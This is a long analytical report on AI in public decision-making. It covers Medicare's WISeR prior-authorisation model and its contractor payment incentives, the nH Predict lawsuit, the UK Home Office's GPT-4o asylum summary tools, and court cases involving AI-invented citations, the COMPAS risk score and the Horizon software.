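| The contractor's software compares the file with Medicare's rules | Hardly anyone, if the software approves it | A decision, normally within three days, or two if delay endangers the patient |
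| A clinician reviews the request before any refusal | The contractor's clinician | The same decision |
| The clinic resubmits a refused request, as often as it likes | Clinic staff and the contractor | Up to three more days each time |
| The two sides discuss the case as part of a resubmission | The treating doctor and the contractor's clinician | The new decision |
| The clinic treats the patient anyway, Medicare denies the claim, and the clinic or patient appeals | Clinic staff or the patient, and the regional company that processes Medicare claims | A ruling on who pays |

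Software alone can approve a request but cannot refuse one. This protects patients from fully automated refusals, but automation bias can still affect the clinician. If the software has already approved the easy requests, the clinician knows that it found a problem with the rest.

Prior authorisation is officially optional. A clinic can treat the patient first and send in the claim, but the contractor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. This review can take weeks or months, and clinics usually have 45 days to answer a request for documents. A clinic that cannot afford to risk the money will therefore request authorisation before treating the patient.

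The last row of the table has a serious weakness. No one can appeal a refusal of prior authorisation, because the right to appeal begins when Medicare denies a claim, and the clinic can't submit a claim until it has provided the treatment. If the clinic goes ahead after a refusal, it must first warn the patient in writing that Medicare will probably not pay. A patient who can't risk the bill therefore can't appeal, and depends on the clinic being willing to resubmit the request.

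### How a refusal earns money

According to GAO, the regional companies that normally review Medicare claims receive the cost of their reviews. WISeR contractors instead receive a share of the spending they avert. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the calculation, which amounts to:

payment = *B* × (1 − *d*) × *r* × *q*

Here *B* is the average Medicare spending on the treatment in that region, and *d* is a discount for claims that Medicare would have denied anyway. The contractor's share is *r*, and *q* adjusts for the accuracy and speed of its decisions. Critics of the model said in a statement reported by Courthouse News that the share can be as high as 20%.

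Suppose the treatment costs $2,000, the discount is 3% and the contractor's share is 20%. The contractor earns $388 if it refuses the request and the refusal stands, and nothing if it approves the request. Its payment therefore rises with refused spending, and refusing an expensive treatment earns it more. If a clinician's review costs the contractor $50, refusing this request is profitable when the refusal has more than about a 13% chance of standing, ignoring the cost of resubmissions. For a $200 treatment, the payment would be under $39, so a refusal would lose money.

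CMS says several safeguards offset the incentive. The contractor gets only one payment per patient for a given treatment, however many times the clinic resubmits, and it must pay for reviewing every resubmission. It gets nothing if it later approves the request, and it loses the payment if an appeal succeeds. These rules discourage a contractor from repeatedly refusing the same sound request. They do little to discourage a first refusal if the clinic then gives up, because the contractor pays for only one review and receives the full payment.

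The quality adjustment could help with those cases, because CMS audits whether decisions follow Medicare's rules. But a low score reduces payments by only 5–10%, according to records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. In the example, a 10% cut would reduce the payment to about $349, and a contractor could make up the loss with 11% more refusals. The threat of losing the contract is a much stronger deterrent, if the audits can detect wrong refusals and CMS is willing to act on them.

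### What the released records show

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records about WISeR and published about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) reports that EFF published more than 800 others in October. The records include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors during the first three months. The table uses Hanson's account of the letters.

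| State | Contractor | What CMS found |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | By late February it had sent no decision letters to clinics or patients |
| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Its online portal had not opened by an extended deadline of 5 February |
| Washington | Virtix Health | Blank or incomplete decision letters, and questionable patterns of refusals |
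| Oklahoma | Humata Health | Not among the four |
| Texas | Cohere Health | Not among the four |

Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said the problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. That may be true, but a patient who has not received a decision still cannot start treatment.

Other records show that one request went unanswered for 83 days. Two contractors alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate doesn't prove that the refusals were wrong, since clinics new to the process may have sent incomplete files and CMS chose these services because it suspected misuse. But an incomplete file is a reason to ask for the missing information, and a contractor that refuses the request instead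 can be paid if the clinic doesn't resubmit.

In Ohio, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. This spared patients from refusals by an untested system, but clinics did the paperwork for a review that did not take place. By March, clinicians there were describing long waits. One wrote of watching three patients cry at the bedside because they had not heard back about a procedure for spinal fractures.

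These comments come from clinics that lose income when Medicare refuses a treatment, and they are not a representative sample, but a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State supports them. Hanson reports that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that used to happen within about two weeks, and that hospitals had hired staff for the paperwork. The state's hospital association carried out the survey in April, so it may not reflect later improvements.

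CMS answers such criticism in general terms in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, which states that a clinician reviews every refusal, that the model does not change what Medicare covers, and that CMS audits contractors and penalises them for wrong refusals. The letters support part of this, since they show that CMS noticed the delays within weeks and threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. CMS could answer the rest with figures on each contractor's refusals, resubmissions and reversals, which it planned to collect.

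CMS also plans to exempt clinics that show they know the rules, probably those with at least 90% of their requests approved. That would save time for careful clinics and let reviewers concentrate on the others. But the records include a 2025 planning document about possibly adding more urgent services, such as cancer treatment and air ambulances, for which a three-day wait would be far more dangerous.

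### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarises the first study of WISeR's effects. The researchers compared patients' records in the six states with those in the rest of the country, over the two years before the launch and the six months after. Use of steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to other states, and use of the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which is good evidence that WISeR caused the drop.

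The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Clinics may have learned what to put in a request, or contractors may have cleared their backlogs. Some of the early drop probably came from patients receiving treatment later.

The study can't show whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Its data don't distinguish between a refused request, a patient who would not make a second five-hour round trip and a doctor who stopped recommending a doubtful injection. If Innovaccer did approve everything at first, any early decline in Ohio came from paperwork and waiting, not refusals.

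### What Medicare Advantage appeals reveal

Private plans have used prior authorisation for much longer, so there are figures on what happens after a refusal. According to a separate KFF analysis, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 50 million requests in 2023 and refused 3.2 million (6.4%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those.

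At these rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 117 appeals and 96 reversals. The other 904 refusals stand, although about 82% of appeals succeed. We don't know how many of the 883 unappealed refusals were wrong, so we can't tell how many more people should have been treated. The table assumes that every reversed refusal was wrong and every refusal upheld on appeal was right.

| Unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals left uncorrected | Share of all wrong refusals that appeals corrected |
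|---|---|---|
| 4% | 35 | 73% |
| 20% | 177 | 35% |
| 50% | 442 | 18% |
| 82% | 724 | 12% |

The last row applies only if appealed cases are a random sample of refusals, which is unlikely. Doctors appeal when they think they can win, for example because they have found a missing test result. Patients are also more likely to appeal if the treatment is expensive or a relative can handle the forms. Others don't appeal because they are too ill or, like some older Australians, fear that a review could make matters worse.

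A random sample gives a better idea of the error rate. The inspector general of the US health department examined refusals that large Medicare Advantage insurers made in one week of June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2023, about 130 of every 1,000 refusals were wrong, which is close to the figure in the first row. In that case, appeals would have corrected most of the errors.

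That is probably too optimistic. Many reversals follow new documents, so some of the 96 may have been reasonable refusals of incomplete requests. If so, more of the 130 wrong refusals would remain uncorrected. A successful appeal also doesn't make up for the weeks a patient spent in pain. Still, the gap between 13% and 82% shows how misleading it is to read an overturn rate as an error rate.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

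The best-known lawsuit over AI and Medicare Advantage involves the same confusion. It concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, which is owned by UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. The tool compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital.

In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that the company used the predictions to cut off care and pressed its staff to keep patients' stays close to the predicted lengths. One patient, 91-year-old Gene Lokken, had broken his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after less than three weeks of physical therapy, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year until he died. UnitedHealth replied that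 the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff plan what care a patient may need. It said it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's rules and the terms of the patient's plan.

The complaint put the tool's error rate at 90% because patients won more than 90% of their appeals. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of members appeal. If both figures were right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Those 20 appeals are very weak evidence about the other 9,980 refusals. But even if only 13% of the refusals were wrong, appeals would correct at most 18 of 1,300 errors, or 1.4%. The low appeal rate therefore weakens the claim of a 90% error rate, but it supports the claim that appeals do not protect patients.

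In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The judge let the families continue with their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because the company had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge also excused the families from completing Medicare's lengthy appeals process first. The ruling means that an insurer's written promise of human review may be enforceable in court, though the judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth had let the tool replace its clinicians.

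### Laws that require a clinician to refuse

Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, by a law firm, describes a growing body of state legislation on health plans' use of AI. Four of the laws are:

| State | In force since | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | Only a physician or other competent licensed professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary |
| Texas | September 2025 | An automated system may not make such a refusal, even in part; the state can audit its use |
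| Maryland | October 2025 | An AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation |

These state laws apply to state-regulated insurers. Medicare follows federal rules, so a WISeR patient in Texas or Arizona generally cannot rely on the state laws. Federal rules also require a suitable clinician to review such refusals in Medicare Advantage, and CMS requires the same in WISeR. Under all these rules, it is harder to prove that the clinician reviewed the request and did not just sign the refusal.

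In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine claims. At that speed, one person could sign the 20,000 WISeR refusals in less than seven hours. At ten minutes each, the refusals would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the work of eight full-time clinicians for three months. A contractor's staffing records would therefore show whether proper review was possible.

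The audit trail for each refusal should include the software's recommendation, the documents the clinician opened, the time they spent and their qualifications. The reasons for the refusal should refer to facts in the patient's file. CMS could also add test requests that clearly meet the rules, mark them as doubtful and count how many the clinicians approve. A clinician who refuses these requests is not reading the files, whereas one who always agrees with the software may just be working with good software.

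A blind review of a random sample of 400 refusals would take about 133 hours, at 20 minutes each. The same kind of review would test Australia's aged-care tool. The sample should include refusals that clinics never resubmitted, because the contractor keeps its payment for those.

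## Asylum claims and courts: AI inside legal processes

WISeR's software compares a patient's file with Medicare's rules. In British asylum cases, AI writes some of what the decision maker reads. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise the interviews in which asylum seekers explain why they fled. If a summary leaves out an important fact, a caseworker may refuse the claim for a reason the claimant already addressed in the interview.

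The claimant can usually appeal, but courts and tribunals have their own problems with AI. Lawyers have cited cases that chatbots invented, and judges have relied on computer output that defendants had no way to test.

### The Home Office's two tools

Asylum Case Summarisation turns an interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short document. Asylum Policy Search answers questions about the department's notes on claimants' home countries, such as whether the police there protect women from violent husbands. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026) that both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o model. All asylum decision makers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

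Caseworkers can use the search tool when they prepare for an interview and when they write the decision. They use the summary to recall what the claimant said. According to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), the department expects them to read the transcript and the policy notes as well, but does not require them to check the AI's text against these sources.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots of both tools between May and December 2024.

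| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

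The survey percentages represent very few people. The 23% who were not fully confident in the summaries were about six caseworkers.

In the pilot, specialists read every summary before caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The department then checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. That finding applies only to summaries that had passed a specialist's check. The department now checks only a small sample of summaries, so inaccurate or incomplete ones can reach caseworkers.

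The time saving is also open to interpretation. It was 32% of the time spent reviewing transcripts, which implies about 49 minutes with a summary and 72 without. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. But caseworkers may also have read the transcripts faster because the summaries had given them an outline. The pilot relied on times that caseworkers logged themselves and did not measure how much of each transcript they read.

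### What happened after the launch

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the immigration law news service EIN, reports that 22% failed the first review. Specialists then examined 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample. If the department chose the 203 at random, the true rate of failure on second review is probably between 11% and 20% of all summaries. This rate is higher than in the pilot, though the specialists may have applied a different standard.

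Open Rights Group objects that the department checked only about 0.3% of summaries. This figure assumes one summary for each of an estimated 70,000 cases, and the department has not disclosed how many summaries there were. A random sample of 203 is large enough for a rough estimate of the overall failure rate, but the more serious problem is that checking a sample does not help the people whose summaries nobody checked.

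The marking method may also miss the most dangerous errors. Illingworth reports that a summary fails if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it leaves out the most important facts, but a low score for this does not by itself make the summary fail. They might still call a summary with a major omission useless, though the rules do not require them to.

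Caseworkers can report a bad summary to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Even if the tool had produced only 1,000 summaries in that time, a 15% failure rate would have meant 150 bad ones. Caseworkers either did not notice most of the bad summaries or did not report them. The policy search tool has no regular quality check, because the department had stopped testing it by August.

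It is unclear whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. According to EIN, Open Rights Group calculated that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing or the mix of cases could explain this, so the figures do not prove that the tools slowed the work. But they suggest that saving 23 minutes of reading matters little if a claim waits months for other reasons.

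The department may soon have to test a different model. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4 in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). A new model could make fewer mistakes overall and still leave out facts that the old one included.

### What claimants are told

In August 2026, the border security minister, Anna Turley, wrote that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" that AI has helped in considering their claim. They can correct the interview transcript, but the department does not show them the summary.

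Three barristers examined this practice for Open Rights Group in March 2026. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they concluded that asylum seekers have a common law right to know that the Home Office uses AI, to know how it does so, and to see the summaries. Their argument is strongest for interview summaries, because claimants know best what they said in the interview. The barristers also warned that a caseworker who relies on a summary may overlook evidence the law requires them to consider, or base the decision on a factual mistake.

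Open Rights Group, the campaign group that commissioned the legal opinion, hopes claimants will use it to challenge decisions, but it is not a court ruling. In a statement reproduced by Newswav, the Home Office replied that AI would not decide claims and would support "faster, high-quality decisions made by trained officials". In October it added that caseworkers cannot use the tools in isolation and that it would publish updated evaluations.

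The barristers were concerned about what the official reads before deciding a claim, and Canada's directive covers summaries of a person's file for the same reason. The reply addresses a different fear, that software decides claims.

The Home Office says its equality assessments show that the tools comply with the law, but Computing reported in 2025 that the department had refused to release the assessment for the summary tool. The department has also withheld the prompt, the instructions that tell the model what to include. Neither tool is in the government's public register of algorithms. The department says it began developing them before registration became mandatory and is completing the records retrospectively.

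The data protection regulator is investigating the department's refusal to explain how staff use the tools and what training they received. Bot Mutiny reports that the borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing topics for next year's inspections, but has not confirmed an inspection.

### How an omission can reach an appeal

Suppose a woman says in her interview that her violent husband is a senior officer in the national police. The summary includes only that he beat her and that the police did not help. Her caseworker looks up police protection in the search tool and gets the answer that officers in the capital usually take such complaints seriously. The refusal letter then states that she could move to the capital and seek police protection there.

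If she appeals, her lawyer can show the tribunal where in the transcript she mentioned her husband's job. The judge can then correct the result, but she will have spent months waiting. She may also have to defend her honesty, for example if the Home Office argues that she added this detail only after the refusal. Someone then has to find the line that shows she mentioned it earlier, and a claimant without a lawyer may not realise how important that line is.

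The transcript alone can't show why the letter ignored her answer. The caseworker may have read it and given it little weight, or may never have noticed it. To find out, the lawyer would need other records:

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Interview transcript | Whether she mentioned her husband's job |
| Summary, as the caseworker saw it | Whether the tool left this out |
| Questions to the search tool, with its answers | Whether the tool misstated the policy, or the caseworker asked too general a question |
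| Prompt and model version | Whether other claimants' summaries are likely to have the same gap |
| Log of documents opened | Whether the caseworker opened the transcript again before deciding |
| Each policy document cited, with its date | Whether it exists and supports the letter |

People can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them, subject to exemptions, but claimants who have never heard of the summaries won't know to ask for them.

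The last record in the table was crucial in the case of a Moroccan woman who said she had suffered forced child marriage, rape and years of abuse. According to The Law Platform, the Home Office refused her claim based on a July 2021 policy note that supposedly showed Morocco offered women like her enough protection. On appeal, a judge of the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals on points of law, could not find the note, and the Home Office's own country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The judge concluded in July 2026 that the note had apparently never existed, and that the references to it "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence".

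The department later produced an unpublished internal note, which did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for such women and described continuing problems, including widespread child marriage. The Home Office did not directly address the judge's remarks about AI, and nobody has shown that either of its two asylum tools was involved. The woman's appeal exposed the error only because the refusal letter named a specific document that a judge could look for, instead of just stating that Morocco protects women.

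Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, reports a similar case in Canada, where an adjudicator relied on a citation to a non-existent source when removing the refugee status of a man who had lived there since 2016. A Federal Court judge said the error undermined the decision.

### Lawyers who cite cases that do not exist

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier rulings. A chatbot can invent a case and cite it with realistic party names, a year and a court. It can also attribute a false ruling to a real case, which is harder to spot.

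The leading English judgment is the High Court's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, Ayinde was seeking housing from a London council, and his lawyers cited five fictitious cases. New Law Journal reported that his solicitors called these "cosmetic errors". The first judge could not establish whether AI had generated them, but ordered the legal team to pay part of the council's costs.

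The second case was a claim for damages against a Qatari bank. *Fake it 'til you… get referred to the SRA*, by the law firm Hausfeld, describes witness statements from the claimant and his solicitor that cited many apparently fictitious authorities. The claimant had done the research himself with the help of AI, and his solicitor had relied on that research without checking it.

The High Court decided against contempt proceedings in both cases. But it said heads of chambers and partners in law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands their duties, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). In future cases, judges will ask whether those leaders did so.

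The best-known American ruling is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), about two New York lawyers who kept defending invented cases after the airline and the judge had questioned them. American courts have sometimes imposed much heavier penalties since.

| Case | What the lawyers filed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*, New York, 2023 | Six invented cases | $5,000 fine, and letters to the judges falsely named as authors |
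| *Ayinde*, London, 2025 | Five invented cases | £2,000 each from the barrister and the law centre, and referral to regulators |
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, Alabama, 2025 | Invented citations in two motions | Public reprimand, removal from the case and referral to the state bar |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California, 2025 | A brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were invented | $10,000 fine |

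The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of rulings about AI-invented material in court filings. It listed more than 500 rulings by November 2025. That count is a minimum because it leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

### The checking falls on opponents and judges

The Upper Tribunal's *UK and R (on the application of Munir) v Secretary of State* (2026) shows how much work a few false citations can cause. In one of the two cases it covers, Judge Blundell tried to find four authorities that a student's solicitors had cited. Two had the names of real cases, one of which Blundell had decided, but the citations were wrong and the rulings did not support the solicitors' arguments. The judge could not find the other two.

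Blundell then had to order the firm to say who had written the document, and the dispute went to a hearing before three judges. In the other case, an adviser first blamed human error for an invented ruling, then later said he might have used the AI mode of Google's search engine by accident. The judges tried the AI mode themselves, and it named several different panels of judges who had supposedly decided the fictitious case.

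Searching for a false citation usually takes longer than confirming a real one, because the reader has to rule out a misprint. Suppose a lawyer cites 20 cases, four of them invented. Confirming a real case takes two minutes, but a reader searches for an invented one for 30 minutes before giving up. The judge and the opposing lawyer would each spend two hours on the invented cases, or four hours in total. The lawyer who filed them could have avoided this by trying to open all 20 before filing, which would have taken 40 minutes at two minutes each.

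A party that spends time dealing with an opponent's fabricated citations might not be compensated. In *Noland*, the California court refused to make the offending lawyer pay the other side's costs, partly because the other side had not noticed the fabrications and alerted the court. This gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations, but their clients pay for the extra work.

British tribunals have tried to return the work of checking citations to the lawyers who file them. In August 2025, the Upper Tribunal gave guidance in *MS (Professional Conduct; AI Generated Documents) Bangladesh* (2025) that lawyers who file false AI citations are likely to be referred to their regulator. The number of fictitious citations still rose considerably in the second half of the year, so the tribunal changed its judicial review form to require lawyers to confirm that each authority exists, that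 the citation leads to it and that it supports the argument. A supervisor who fails to catch a junior colleague's false citation is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work.

The third check is the most useful, because a search of a legal database will not reveal that a real case says something other than what is claimed. The Home Office could adopt the same three checks for policy documents cited in refusal letters. They would have prevented the mistake in the Moroccan woman's letter, and a caseworker could do them in a few minutes.

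The tribunal described specialist legal AI software as enormously useful to trained professionals, but warned lawyers against uploading confidential documents to open tools such as ChatGPT. The adviser in the Google case had used ChatGPT to summarise Home Office decision letters for his clients. A claimant could therefore receive a decision based partly on an AI summary, then learn what the decision says from a second AI summary.

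### When the machine's output is the evidence

A risk score is harder to check than a citation, which someone can test by looking for the case. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The sentencing court had a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely defendants are to offend again. It rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge referred to this when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so Loomis could not examine how the program had weighed the facts about him.

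In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because he could check his own answers and criminal record, and because the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use a risk score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Any report containing a score must also warn them, among other things, that the method is secret and that the scores are based on group data.

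Checking the inputs helps only if the inputs are wrong. If the program gave too much weight to age, Loomis could confirm that it had his age right and still miss the problem. The written warnings are also of limited use, because they caution judges without indicating how far off the score could be.

The committee that drafts US federal evidence rules has proposed a draft Rule 707, which would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness. The evidence would have to meet the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The party would need to show that the output rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. The draft exempts simple scientific instruments.

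Supporters say the rule would stop parties from avoiding scrutiny by submitting a printout instead of calling an expert. Critics worry that it might encourage this by giving parties an official way to submit machine output without an expert. The committee published the draft in August 2025 and accepted comments until February 2026. The rule is not in force, and under the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

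Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, because he was in a state court and even federal courts do not apply the ordinary rules of evidence at sentencing. Those rules also generally do not bind officials who decide benefit or immigration cases. The people most likely to face an AI output without a lawyer would therefore gain little from the rule.

English criminal courts take nearly the opposite approach and presume that a computer works properly unless there is evidence that it does not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to prove that a computer was working properly before relying on its records, but Parliament repealed this requirement. Meanwhile, the Post Office was prosecuting people who ran its branches for theft and false accounting because its Horizon accounting software showed money missing. Defendants who blamed the software had to produce evidence of a fault, but the Post Office and the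 supplier, Fujitsu, held the error records. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases linked to Horizon, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024. The government asked for evidence in early 2025 on whether to change the presumption, but had not changed it by the end of that year. The MP Allison Gardner argues in a foreword to Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, that independent audits, including audits to assist courts, would help prevent another such scandal.

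AI output can also enter a case through the claimant's own evidence. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes an asylum appeal in which the tribunal had to decide how much weight to give a witness letter that ChatGPT had translated. A tribunal can ask a human translator to explain a disputed word, but a chatbot's explanation would itself need checking. Because the claimant has the original letter, another translator can check the translation against it.

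### A right to test the system

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, proposes *evidentiary rights*, which would give people access to the evidence they need to dispute an algorithmic decision. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot tell from that whether it is correct. Stewart would let them change the inputs and see how this affects the score, without seeing the model. For the riskiest systems, a licensed representative would run the tests. The tests could take place before a lawsuit is filed, when most disputes occur.

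Loomis's lawyer could have entered a different age or one fewer arrest and recorded how the score changed. This would have shown how heavily the program weighed each fact without revealing its code, but checking whether those weights predicted crime accurately requires data on many defendants.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms from 19 countries:

| Access to evidence | Won or settled | Lost | Unresolved | Success rate in resolved cases |
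|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six people who lost despite full access had sued online platforms that a US law protects from liability. One successful case was the US employment regulator's claim against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, which settled for $365,000. The regulator could compare results across applicants and show that the hiring software rejected older people, whereas Loomis had only his own score.

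The gap between 9% and 97% greatly overstates what access would achieve. Only 11 cases without access had ended, so one more win would have doubled their success rate. People with strong cases are also more likely to obtain evidence, and Stewart acknowledges that this selection almost certainly affects the results. In addition, a borderline case counted as having partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable allegations, and such claimants would tend to do better anyway. The numbers are consistent with evidence making a difference, but they do not measure how much.

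Companies object that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and public bodies also cite security. Open Rights Group's *New report* says that British officials routinely use national security as a reason to refuse or censor information about AI in immigration. Secrecy may sometimes be justified for tools that detect smuggling or fraud, but it is much harder to justify withholding a summary of a claimant's own words from that claimant. The summary contains no code, and the claimant already has the transcript. If the department fears that publishing the prompt would help people tailor their answers, an independent expert could examine it in confidence, much as European courts can examine a credit agency's formula.

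Delay is a more serious objection. Across 1,000 cases, the summaries save caseworkers about 383 hours. If every claimant spent half an hour going through the summary with an interpreter, this would take 500 hours of interpreters' time. If 15% then reported an error and each correction took a caseworker an hour, that would add 150 hours, bringing the total to 650, far more than the tool saves.

The department could spend less time on this by sending the summary only with refusals. If it refused half of the claims, the work would take 325 hours, leaving a small time saving. People would then see the mistake only after the decision, but still in time to appeal.

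Secrecy can cause delays too. In Stewart's sample, 17 of the 28 cases without access to evidence were unresolved, compared with 31 of the 140 with access. Some cases may be unresolved only because they are newer, but arguments over disclosure can take years.

An easier improvement would be to link each statement in a summary to the matching line of the transcript. The designers left these links out of the pilot to keep the tool simple, but some caseworkers said that this reduced the time they saved. With links, a caseworker or lawyer could check a doubtful statement in seconds, though they would still have to read the whole transcript to find an omission.
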